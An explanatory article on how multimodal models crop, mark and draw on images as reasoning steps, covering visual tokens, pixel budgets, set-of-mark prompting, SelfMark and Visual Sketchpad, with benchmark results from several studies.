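# Cropping, Marking and Drawing on Images as Reasoning Steps in Multimodal Models

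## How a model sees an image, and what a manipulation step changes

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can give it a photograph and ask what colour the van is. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. Since about 2023, researchers have also built systems in which software alters the image and gives the new version to the model before it answers. The software may cut out and enlarge part of a photograph, number the objects in it, or draw a line across it. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) surveys this approach, which is now usually called "thinking with images".

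An enlarged crop contains nothing that the original photograph lacked. It can still help because of how the photograph is processed before it reaches the language model.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into lists of numbers, so a model needs a picture in the same form. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network called a vision encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers and a connector adapts those lists for the language model.

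*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes how Qwen3.8 encodes an image. The encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers then adjust each patch's numbers based on the other patches. Finally, a merger combines each two-by-two group of patches into one visual token, which therefore represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The token replaces the square's 3,072 colour values with 2,048 numbers.

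Qwen2.5-VL, the model in many of the experiments on cropping, has smaller patches of 14 pixels, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes the height and width of every image to multiples of 28. The number of tokens is the area of the resized image divided by the area of a token. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, whose tokens cover larger squares.

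The language model receives these tokens and the words of the question, but not the pixels. The initial encoding of the whole image is called the first pass. If the first-pass tokens leave out a detail, the model can only guess at it.

### The pixel budget

Visual tokens cost money and time because the language model has to process every one. A single high-resolution image expands into thousands of them, far more than the text of the question (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Error Yields to Scale*). According to *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026), the problem is worse with long documents, prompts with many images, video, and models that run on the user's own device.

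Developers set a pixel budget, the largest number of pixels a model accepts for an image, and software shrinks anything larger before the encoder runs. Early models resized every image to a square of 224 or 336 pixels a side. Qwen2-VL let the number of tokens vary with the image, and the budget became a setting. Hugging Face's library for running open models lets users choose a minimum and maximum number of pixels for Qwen2.5-VL. Google's *Vision understanding* guide for its open Gemma models lists five budgets, from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

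A 4000 by 3000 pixel photograph might contain a road sign 60 pixels wide. The photograph has 12 million pixels, 15 times a budget of 0.8 million, so each side has to shrink by the square root of 15, or about 3.9 times. This reduces the photograph to roughly 1033 by 775 pixels and the sign to a width of about 15. The sign then fills less than a third of the area of a 28-pixel-wide token, and pole, sky and passing traffic fill the rest.

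Now go back to the original file, cut out a square of 240 pixels around the sign, and enlarge it four times per side. The sign is 240 pixels wide again and spans 8.6 tokens, call it nine. In the first pass the whole square had about five tokens; it now has more than 1,100. This is crop-and-zoom: cutting out a region and showing it again with more visual tokens than it had in the first pass. (Strictly, the enlarged crop has 0.92 million pixels, which is over the budget. If the first-pass budget also caps the crop, as it does in the experiments of Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, the enlargement stops at about 3.7 times and the sign gets eight tokens per side.)

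Three things have changed at once. The sign went from 15 real pixels across to 60, which gave the model new detail. Interpolation then enlarged those 60 pixels to 240, which added tokens but no information. The sign's surroundings were also removed. Ge and colleagues designed their experiments to find out which of these changes produces the benefit.

The budget of 0.8 million pixels is a laboratory setting, and current commercial models accept far more. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers, Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic shrinks an image to the largest size that satisfies both limits. OpenAI measures images in squares of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original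 size and rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 squares. At the "high" detail setting, the image has to fit into 2,500 squares. Applying these rules to the photograph with the sign gives the following.

| Setting | Photograph after shrinking | Width of the sign | Tokens across the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.8 million pixels, 28-pixel tokens | 1033 × 775 | 15 pixels | 0.6 |
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1269 × 952 | 19 pixels | 0.7 |
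| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 1830 × 1375 | 27 pixels | 0.9 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 33 pixels | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4000 × 3000 | 60 pixels | 1.9 |

Even in the last row, where nothing shrinks, the sign occupies about four tokens out of 11,750.

### Where else a small detail gets lost

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes two ways, besides shrinking, that a model can lose a detail. First, the grid of patches falls at fixed intervals, so moving the image by a few pixels can split a letter that used to sit inside one patch. Second, the language model's attention, the mechanism that weights the different parts of its input, has to spread over every token, so the few relevant tokens compete with thousands of others. The evidence for this dilution of attention is mixed. When Schild and de Melo padded images with blank space, long thin canvases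 did more damage than canvases padded on all sides, although the thin ones had fewer tokens. Dilution alone would predict the opposite, and they attribute the damage to the unusual proportions.

The encoder also blurs detail inside a token. The AllSpark Team tried to reconstruct striped patterns from the output of Qwen3.8's encoder, and recovered less than half of the variation once a pattern repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, which is wider than a token. Their example is a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, small enough to need no shrinking. The model counted three stripes when they covered two tokens, and four when the picture was enlarged so that they covered eight.

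A detail can survive encoding and still go unused. The same team put between 6 and 20 small shapes into a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier could read the correct number from the tokens every time, but the language model's own count failed completely once there were more shapes than tokens. A model can therefore miss a detail for at least two reasons, either because the pixels never arrived or because they arrived in a form the language model handles badly.

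### Text, tool call, returned image, more text

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, began with text problems. From 2022 on, researchers extended it to questions about images, with the model encoding the picture once and then reasoning entirely in words. Su and colleagues think this is too narrow because of a "semantic gap" between discrete words and continuous visual scenes. Their clearest example is a geometry problem that needs an extra line in the figure. A model reasoning only in words has to work out the consequences of the line by algebra, but if the line is drawn, the new right angle or pair of matching triangles is visible. This analogy with how people use sketchpads makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that a given model benefits from the sketch.

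What replaces the single encoding is a loop. For the road sign it goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the shrunken photograph into about a thousand visual tokens, and the language model receives them with the question.
2. The model writes some text, for instance that the sign is near the right-hand edge and too small to read.
3. The model writes a tool call. This is a structured request, here the word "crop" and the coordinates of a rectangle.
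4. A program outside the model carries out the request on the original file.
5. The encoder turns the resulting picture, the returned image, into further visual tokens, which join the conversation after everything already in it.
6. The model writes more text, which may be the answer or another tool call.

Tools other than cropping fit the same loop. Qwen2-VL operates a smartphone using a format with separate fields for the function (such as a tap), its arguments, the result (a new screenshot) and the model's reply. This sequence repeats until the task is done.

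The loop leaves the first-pass tokens unchanged, so the model ends up with a blurred picture and a sharp fragment and has to work out how they fit together. *ResVision* explains that the Qwen models make this harder by restarting the position numbering at the crop's own top-left corner.

The model also has to choose the rectangle from the same blurred first pass that made the crop necessary. Claude, for example, gives coordinates on the shrunken image, and the program has to scale them back up to the original. In the road-sign example, an error of one token is 28 pixels in the shrunken image and about 108 in the original file. The 240-pixel square leaves only 90 pixels on each side of the sign, so an error of one token can cut off part of it. Each round also takes time, since the program has to run and the encoder has to run again. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026)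 give this delay as their reason for trying to train models to get the benefit of zooming in the first pass.

### Cropping, marking and drawing

Cropping gives a region more tokens, and sometimes pixels the model has not yet seen, but leaves out the region's surroundings. It suits questions that depend on a small detail in the image.

Marking lays a number, letter, box or mask over a region so that text can refer to it. "The cup marked 7" is easier to write, and to check, than a description of one cup among twelve. A mark adds no detail about the scene, and it can hide some of the detail already there.

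Drawing adds something that was not in the original photograph or figure, such as the extra line in the geometry problem. In Su and colleagues' running example, a model has to fit a larger sofa into a cluttered room, so it writes code that draws a floor plan where it can try out positions.

Either a program or the model itself can control these manipulations. In the first case, the program prepares the image before the model receives it. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) splits a large image into quarters, and those into quarters again, until the pieces fit the encoder, and has the model describe each piece in words. It splits the image the same way whatever the question is. In the second case, the model decides whether and how to manipulate the image, and does so by writing tool calls. It may pick from a fixed list of tools or write its own code. Developers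 often train this behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer.

Some systems divide the work of cropping between the model and a separate tool. In *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023), the model lists the objects it needs but cannot make out, and a separate search model looks for them and crops them out. When a program does all the cropping, a gain in performance shows how much a good crop helps, but when the model does it, the gain also depends on the model's ability to find the right region.

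Some models generate a new image as an intermediate reasoning step, and others reason in hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network that never become words or images. Neither kind uses an external tool, so the question of what a tool call adds doesn't apply to them.

### Testing with and without the tool

Most studies of these methods use V\*Bench, which Wu and Xie published with their search method. It has 191 questions about large photographs, 2246 by 1582 pixels on average. The model has to name an attribute of one object, such as its colour or material, in 115 questions and give the relative position of two objects in the other 76. All are multiple choice, with four options for open questions and two for either-or questions, so random guessing scores about 36%. A difference of two percentage points between methods equals about four questions.

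Models now accept more pixels per image than they used to. An encoder that takes 336×336-pixel images has to shrink each side of the average V\*Bench photograph by a factor of nearly seven. Under Anthropic's current limits, the same photograph takes 4,617 tokens and doesn't have to be shrunk. Cropping it can still give Claude more tokens per object and less clutter, but it adds no pixels that Claude hasn't already received.

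HR-Bench, from Wang, Ding and colleagues, is harder in this respect, with 200 questions about images of around 8K resolution (a standard 8K frame is 7680 by 4320 pixels). Half are about the attributes of single objects and half about the relative positions of several. A second version asks the same questions about 4K images cropped from the 8K ones around the relevant objects, which leaves less image to search. Because models can favour an option for its place in the list, HR-Bench asks each question once for every option, rotating the order each time, and averages the results. A standard 8K frame needs 32,400 squares, which is too many even for GPT-6 Astra's default setting, so OpenAI rejects it unless the user shrinks it first or chooses a lower detail setting.

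A model that crops may score high on either test because it is larger or better trained than its rivals, rather than because of the tool. A cleaner comparison runs the same model with and without the tool. Without it, the model answers from the first pass alone, which is called direct answering. The tool gap is the model's accuracy with the tool minus its accuracy under direct answering. The pixel budget of the direct run matters, because a tight one lowers direct accuracy and inflates the gap. The gap is also a net figure, so it can be zero because the tool changed no answers, or because it corrected ten and made ten others wrong.

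Wei and colleagues' benchmark, ZoomBench, tests a model on the same question twice, once with the full image and once with a ready-made crop of the correct region. This leaves the model's choice of region out of the comparison.

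## Numbered marks on image regions: set-of-mark prompting

In autumn 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe a photograph in detail but rarely gave accurate coordinates for things in it, even for a single dog. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, worked around this without changing the model. They used other software to divide the photograph into regions and print a number on each, so that GPT-4V could answer with a number instead of a position. They called the technique set-of-mark prompting.

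### How the marks get onto the image

First, a segmentation model divides the image into regions that correspond to objects or parts of objects, and produces a mask for each region, which is a map of its pixels. Yang and colleagues collected several of these models because they have different strengths. MaskDINO is precise, SEEM recognises objects outside a fixed vocabulary, and SAM and Semantic-SAM can also separate the parts of an object. The user chooses the model and how finely it divides the image.

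The next step is to choose the kind of mark. Numbers and letters take up little space, and GPT-4V could read them. Boxes and coloured masks can be added to show how far a region extends. The choice depends on the picture, since numbers printed over a page of arithmetic would be hard to tell apart from the sums. Yang and colleagues left this decision to the user.

The marks then need positions. The obvious place for a number is the middle of its region, but this goes wrong when one object sits on another. If a cup stands in the middle of a table, the table's number lands on the cup. Yang and colleagues wrote a short algorithm to prevent this:

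1. Sort the regions from smallest to largest, so that the cup comes before the table.
2. Remove from each region the pixels that smaller regions already cover. The table now has a cup-shaped hole in it.
3. For each remaining pixel, measure the distance to the nearest edge of the region, and print the number at the pixel where this distance is largest. The cup keeps its number in the middle, and the table's number moves to the widest clear part of the tabletop.

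If a region is so small that the number would cover it, the program prints the number slightly to one side. GPT-4V could usually still match the number to the region.

GPT-4V then receives the marked image in place of the original, together with a question. The question can refer to the marks, as in "Can I put the fruits in 3 into 2?", but doesn't have to. GPT-4V makes no tool call because the marks are added before it sees the image. When its answer contains a number, the program looks up the corresponding mask. This lets a model that can only write text pick out the exact outline of an object. Visual Sketchpad, which gives a model drawing tools, includes this kind of marking among them.

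### Why a number is easier than coordinates

To put a box around a cup, a language model has to write four numbers token by token, each with hundreds of possible values, and all four have to be nearly right. If the image has marks, the model only has to pick one label out of perhaps a dozen. Reading the label is ordinary text recognition, and the segmentation model has already found the object's edges. Yang and colleagues also suspected that strings of coordinates interrupt the natural language a model is good at and make poor use of the spatial information in its vision encoder. They did not test that idea separately.

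Printed numbers also give the model a fixed name for each object while it reasons. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports how two recent models referred to the shapes in a picture. With no numbers printed, the Gemini model numbered the shapes itself in 52.0% of its responses and went through them by rows or columns in another 31.5%. The GPT model did one or the other in 15.5% and referred to the shapes ambiguously in the rest. Once the shapes had printed numbers, Gemini used them in every response and GPT in 86.0%. The marks therefore made more difference to the GPT model.

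### The GPT-4V experiments of 2023

OpenAI had not yet released an API for GPT-4V, so Yang and colleagues pasted the marked images into ChatGPT by hand, with a new chat for each case. This kept the samples small. The table compares GPT-4V with specialist models, each built for one kind of task.

| Task (test set) | Sample | GPT-4V with marks | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object a phrase describes, as a box (RefCOCOg) | 100 images, 177 objects | 86.4% | Grounding DINO, 86.1% |
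| Find the same object, as an exact outline (RefCOCOg) | 100 images, 177 objects | 75.6 overlap | PolyFormer, 67.2 |
| Match the phrases of a caption to regions (Flickr30K) | 100 images, 274 phrases | 89.2% | Grounding DINO, 90.5% |
| Name each marked region (COCO) | 100 images, 567 regions | 75.7% | MaskDINO, 80.7% |
| Name each marked region (ADE20K) | 100 images, 488 regions | 63.4% | OpenSeeD, 23.4% |
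| Follow objects from one video frame to another (DAVIS) | 71 images, 157 objects | 78.8 | SegGPT, 75.6 |

The first row shows the best-known result. RefCOCOg pairs photographs with phrases that each describe one object, and a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the total area the two cover. GPT-4V got 25.7% without marks, when it had to write the coordinates itself, and 86.4% with them.

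The 61-point gain came from two models working together, because MaskDINO drew the boxes and GPT-4V only chose among them. The lead over Grounding DINO in the same row amounts to less than one object out of 177, and Grounding DINO's figure comes from the full validation set, not the sample. The second row is better evidence that GPT-4V could beat a specialist model, because Yang and colleagues ran PolyFormer on the same images and it scored eight points lower. In the two naming tasks, the marks followed outlines drawn by human annotators, so GPT-4V only had to pick a name from a list.

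The kind of mark also affected the results. On Flickr30K, numbers with coloured masks gave 84.4%, and adding boxes raised this to 89.2%, which is about 13 more correct answers across 274 phrases.

### Missing regions, hidden detail and lower accuracy

If the segmentation model misses the correct object or merges it with its neighbour, that object has no number of its own, and the language model cannot choose it. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by replacing MaskDINO's masks with the human annotations on RefCOCOg, which raised the average overlap from 75.6 to 90.1. Most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous or incorrect annotations.

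The placement algorithm did not prevent all confusion. In one photograph, a person wore a backpack, and both had numbers. GPT-4V gave the backpack's number for the person, apparently because that number appeared on the person's upper body.

Every mark also covers some of the picture. *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025) compared marking styles with the open model Qwen2 and found that boxes with labels on a black background worked best. Label size hardly mattered, so the paper used a smaller one to hide less of the scene. Marks can also be hard to see. In *Describe Anything* (2025), which covers captioning chosen regions, set-of-mark prompting gave worse results than the paper's own prompting method, mostly because the marks blended into the object or the background.

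No marker style is a safe default either. BLINK, a benchmark for visual perception, uses labelled markers to show a model which points to compare for depth. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that the open model InternVL3 fell from fourth to eighth place on this task when squares replaced the usual red circles. Larger label text raised it to third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper found no style that was best or worst for every model.

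The clearest case of marks lowering accuracy comes from Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Mark*. They tested three small open models on everyday questions about photographs, with 1,000 images from each dataset and about four questions per image on the two VQA sets. Each model answered from the raw image, from an image with coloured masks, and from one with masks and numbers. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are percentages of correct answers:

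| Image | GQA | VQAv1 | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 61.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |
| Coloured masks | 53.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Coloured masks and numbers | 61.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Frisoni and colleagues attribute the loss to Qwen referring to the wrong regions. But on the two VQA sets, masks without numbers lowered its scores just as much, so the coloured overlay probably caused much of the loss. The other two models' scores changed much less. Gemma-3-4B stayed within a point of its raw-image score on all three sets, and LlamaV-o1 gained 1.8 points on GQA and lost 2.5 on VQAv1.

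Most of these questions ask for a word, such as a colour or a yes, which the model can give without a number, so the marks do some harm and bring little benefit. When Frisoni and colleagues added arrows between objects, with labels such as "above" or "behind", Qwen's scores on the VQA sets rose to 82.5 and 80.5, well above its scores with the raw image. The arrows show relations that the question may ask about. They worked best with 3 to 10 objects, and with more than that the extra drawing became noise.

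### Teaching models to read marks

Yang and colleagues tried set-of-mark prompting on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, two open models of the time, and neither could use the numbers well. In *List Items One by One*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024) investigated why. Using marks requires reading the labels, recognising the objects, and connecting each label to its object. LLaVA-1.5 could do the first two, and plots of its attention showed that it attended to the numbers. But when asked to list the marked items in a picture of a bird, it wrote an ordinary caption. For a vase with seven marks, it listed more than seven items, most of them the vase again.

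Yan and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's training data contained too few marked images. They trained a classifier to find such images in two datasets used to teach LLaVA to connect pictures and text, then checked the 2,000 most likely candidates from each by hand. They found 12 marked images in the set of 595,000 and 86 in the set of 558,000.

The team then made its own training examples. Semantic-SAM put numbers on photographs, and GPT-4V described the numbered items in order. GPT-4V made mistakes, such as matching a number to a distant object that was easier to describe, so the team added hand-written examples to the prompt. After training on 10,000 lists, LLaVA-1.5 listed marked items more accurately than GPT-4V did without special training. Increasing the number of lists from 50,000 to 100,000 improved accuracy only slightly.

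The training also helped on ordinary images with no marks. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's score rose from 68.2 to 69.6 on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, and from 70.7 to 75.3 on a set of open-ended questions. Adding marks to the test images raised three of five benchmark scores and lowered the other two. The lists seem to have taught the model to connect words with particular objects, and after that the marks added little.

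### Marks for agents that click

Numbered marks suit computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing actions, because the agent can choose what to click from a list. In a browser, the program that adds the marks can read the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and fields that exists for screen readers. Without such a list, the program needs a segmentation model, and parts of an interface often lie inside one another. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) kept both numbers when one element contained another and gave priority to the smaller element when two overlapped.

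Early scores on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, were low, and marks made no real difference. In the scores collected by *OSWorld-Human* (2025), GPT-4V completed 11.5% of the tasks with marks and 11.4% with a plain screenshot plus the accessibility tree. By mid-2025 the best agents reached about 40% from plain screenshots, though they could take 50 or 100 steps per task, while GPT-4V was limited to 15.

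Since then, models have become much better at giving coordinates. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can give a point inside a named element on a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. GPT-4o scored 0.8% when *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) introduced the test, while GPT-6 Astra scores 93.17%, according to *GroundAnything* (2026). *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.88% on the easier ScreenSpot-V2 and 86.70% on OSWorld-G. On computer screens, the strongest models mostly no longer have the problem that set-of-mark prompting solved for GPT-4V.

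*GPTNT* (2026) compares marks and coordinates in the same models, in a video game where one player defuses a bomb while another reads out the manual. The models had to indicate the right part of the bomb by choosing a mark or giving coordinates. The GPT model scored 80.4% with marks and 4.5% with coordinates, while the Gemini model scored 83.9% and 68.6%. Gemini often found the right part but missed the narrow zone that counted as a hit.

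Marks were clearly better for both. But GPT's 4.5% is so low that a mismatched coordinate format may partly explain it. The test program for *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, treats GPT-5.4's coordinates as raw pixels and converts Gemini's from a scale of 0 to 1,000. Using the wrong format would put nearly every click in the wrong place. The models tested in *GPTNT* also predate GPT-6 Astra, for which the gap should be smaller.

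Web agents now often work without marks. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a small Microsoft agent that needs no accessibility tree when it runs and predicts click positions from the screenshot. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, compared its successors with agents that use marks:

| Agent | How it selects a target | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | marks | 79.3% | 55.4% |
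| GPT-5 | marks | 90.6% | 57.7% |
| Fara1.5-27B | coordinates | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | coordinates | 93.4% | 83.4% |

The table shows that agents can work without marks, but not that marks make an agent worse, because GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 and the Fara model had special training on web tasks. On the team's own set of less common web tasks, GPT-5 with marks finished 45.1% and Fara1.5-27B finished 40.2%.

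Marks can also help check an agent's actions, not only choose them. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that judges whether each action worked by looking at how the screen changed. Without marks to direct it to the relevant area, its success rate on OSWorld-Verified fell by 2.72%. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a program draws one red circle at the target of each proposed click, and a model judges how well the click fits the instruction. Each proposal gets its own copy of the screenshot to avoid the confusion of many marks on one image.

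### SelfMark: marks inside the model

In all of these systems, a program outside the model draws the marks as pixels. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelfMark, in which the model itself writes marks directly as visual tokens. SelfMark starts from an ordinary vision-language model, here Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and works in three steps.

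1. Locate. After reading the image and the question, the model chooses a type of mark. It then processes one extra placeholder for every visual token, all at once, and predicts where within that token's square the marks should go. Each square has 16 cells, so a mark can be finer than a token.
2. Mark. A small extra network, the editor, turns these predictions into a second grid of tokens that lines up with the first. The editor never receives the image. In training, Liu and colleagues drew the correct marks in red on a blank canvas, ran the canvas through the vision encoder, and trained the editor to reproduce the encoder's output.
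3. Read. The model answers from the original visual tokens, the question and the new mark tokens.

SelfMark uses points to count objects, paths to find a route through a maze-like map, and lines to follow one curve through a tangle. Its fourth mark type is a box for small details. The system cuts the boxed region out of the full-resolution image and encodes it again, so this is crop-and-zoom with no separate tool call.

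Liu and colleagues trained a single model on all four kinds of task, using labels for the correct positions as well as the correct answers. They compared it with the same model after further training on the same questions without marks, and then ran a series of controls:

| Condition | Routes found (400 maps) | Average counting error (1,190 images) | V\*Bench | Curves traced (600 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
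| Further training, no marks | 78.0% | 17.87 | 80.8% | 13.9% |
| SelfMark | 92.9% | 14.44 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| SelfMark, marks removed at test time | 76.8% | 16.74 | 80.3% | 13.0% |
| SelfMark, marks mirrored left to right | 76.3% | 14.41 | 79.4% | 17.4% |
| SelfMark, correct marks supplied | 99.1% | 6.35 | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Trained on the position labels, no marks | 72.6% | 15.00 | 79.3% | 46.0% |

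SelfMark also scored higher on HR-Bench, with 75.1% against 71.8% on the 4K images and 71.4% against 63.7% on the 8K images. Random guessing on the curves gives about 15%, so the model without marks had learned nothing there.

Removing the marks at test time lowers every score, but a model may do badly without marks simply because it was trained with them. The last row is a fairer comparison because Liu and colleagues trained that version separately, with the same position labels but no marks. In route planning, the version without marks is 20 points worse. In curve tracing, the position labels alone account for 32 of the 36 points that SelfMark gains. Most of the improvement in counting also comes without marks, and mirroring the marks leaves the counting error unchanged, presumably because a mirrored picture has the same number of dots. The V\*Bench gain comes from the crop.

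Training the editor on drawn marks was essential for curve tracing. When Liu and colleagues trained another version in which the editor learned only from whether the answers were right, accuracy on curve tracing fell to 15.0%. Supplying the correct positions didn't help, which means the model had learned to ignore the marks. Route planning held up better, at 87.3%.

With a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, the advantage shrinks. SelfMark scores 88.6% on V\*Bench against 86.1% for the version without marks, and 82.2% against 71.8% on the curves. The Qwen2.5 version takes 1.08 seconds per V\*Bench question, about twice as long as the same model without marks, while DeepEyes, a model that crops through tool calls, takes 3.83 seconds.

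The main weakness is still mark placement. Liu and colleagues show four failures: a route that enters a hole, a line that switches to another curve at a crossing, a crop of the wrong object, and a dense group of markers that the model undercounted. The same model answered all four questions correctly when given the correct marks.

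## Drawing with code: Visual Sketchpad and Whiteboard-of-Thought

A model that can only write text can still make pictures by writing drawing code for an outside program to run. The first systems built on this idea never gave the result back to the model. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 turns an instruction into a short program that calls ready-made vision models. To answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets, the program finds the people, crops the area to one side of them, and uses a question-answering model to check whether that area contains a small truck. ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) does the same in ordinary Python. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, it finds 8 muffins and 2 children, divides, and returns 4. In both systems the program's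 output is the answer, and the model that wrote the program never sees the image.

This design produced better results than its components did alone. On RefCOCO, ViperGPT found the object that a phrase describes in 72.0% of cases, while the detector it calls gets 55.0% by itself. On GQA, VisProg scored 50.5%, against 47.8% for its own question-answering model. But the model fixes the plan before any tool has processed the image. If the detector misses one of the eight muffins, the program divides 7 by 2, rounds down and returns 3, and no later step can catch the mistake. Wrong programs were the largest source of VisProg's errors on GQA, affecting 16% of the questions that Gupta and Kembhavi checked by hand.

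### Thought, action, observation

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, sent the drawing back to the model. Their system needs no training. GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo receives a prompt that describes the available Python functions, with worked examples, and then works in rounds:

1. Thought. The model writes what it needs to find out and what drawing would help.
2. Action. It writes a block of Python that makes the drawing, and a program runs the code.
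3. Observation. A function called `display` puts the resulting picture into the conversation, along with anything the code printed.

In its next thought, the model can use the question and all earlier thoughts, code and pictures. The rounds continue until it gives an answer.

For mathematics, the tools are standard plotting packages. Matplotlib draws functions and geometric figures, networkx draws graphs (points joined by lines), and a chess package draws boards. For photographs, the functions call specialist vision models. One detects objects by name and draws numbered boxes around them. Another divides the image into coloured, numbered regions, so the model can choose when to use set-of-mark prompting. A third produces a depth map in which warmer colours mark closer areas. Two simpler functions crop a region and lay one image over another.

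Another tool searches for things too small for the detector to find in the full image. It slides a window one third as wide and one third as tall as the image across it in steps of two ninths, which gives four positions in each direction, or 16 windows in all. The tool runs the detector on each window and returns the windows where the detector found something.

Hu and colleagues print a log that shows why the observation step is useful. The model is asked whether a tiny red balloon is above or below a tiny white one. It calls the detector first, gets back an image with no boxes, and notes that the detector failed. It then tries the sliding window, which returns several enlarged patches. Two of them show both balloons, with the red one below, and the model answers correctly. A VisProg program would have had no detections to use after the first call.

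### The angles of a triangle

The project page for *Visual Sketchpad* uses a classic proof as its example, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Take a triangle with corners A at (0, 4), B at (−3, 0) and C at (5, 0). In geometry problems, the model receives the figure together with the matplotlib code that drew it, so it adds a line to the figure by adding a line of code. Its thought is to draw a line through A parallel to the base BC. In outline, the action looks like this:

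```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

# the figure as given
plt.plot([0, -3, 5, 0], [4, 0, 0, 4], "k")

# added by the model: a line through A, parallel to BC
plt.plot([-5, 5], [4, 4], "r--")

display(plt.gcf())
```

The returned image shows the triangle with a dashed horizontal line through its top vertex, A. The angle at B is 53.1 degrees, because BA rises 4 units over 3, and the angle at C is 38.7 degrees, because CA rises 4 over 5. The dashed line is parallel to the base, so it meets AB at the same 53.1 degrees on the left of A and AC at the same 38.7 degrees on the right. The triangle's own angle at A, 88.2 degrees, lies between them. Together the three angles form a straight line, and 53.1 + 88.2 + 38.7 = 180. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, so it holds for every triangle.

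A model could also have calculated all three angles from the coordinates in the code, without looking at the new picture. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that it used the picture.

### Results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

Hu and colleagues tested both models on seven mathematical tasks and seven visual ones. Most of the mathematical tasks give the problem as text, such as a formula, a table of connections or a line of chess notation, which the model can turn into a picture with Sketchpad. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

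| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | with Sketchpad | GPT-4o | with Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems | 37.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Largest flow through a network | 32.8 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
| Do two graphs have the same structure? | 62.5 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| Are two points in a graph connected? | 66.0 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| Is a function convex or concave? | 57.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
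| Is a function even, odd or neither? | 80.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Outcome of a chess position | 50.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| V\*Bench | 52.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| MMVP (details that image encoders often miss) | 71.0 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Which point is closer to the camera? | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| Spatial relations | 68.5 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Jigsaw | 64.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
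| Same point in two photographs | 48.8 | 52.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Matching parts of different objects | 30.9 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-4o improved on all fourteen tasks, by an average of 12 points on the mathematical ones and 8.6 on the visual ones. The smallest gain was one point on MMVP, or three of its 300 questions. Finding the right region or drawing a box around it probably helps little on MMVP, because the difficulty lies in what the encoder can distinguish. The next smallest gain was 2.3 points on connected points, where GPT-4o was already nearly perfect. Chess improved by 3.5 points. Geometry, the task that best fits the idea of an auxiliary line, improved by 4.2 points, which was also among the smallest gains.

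Plotting a function to judge whether it is even or odd helped GPT-4o but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by nine points. An even function is a mirror image of itself across the vertical axis, and a plot can look symmetric when the function is not. Substituting −x into the formula gives an exact answer. Hu and colleagues agree that algebra is the right method for a person, but they found the models unreliable at it.

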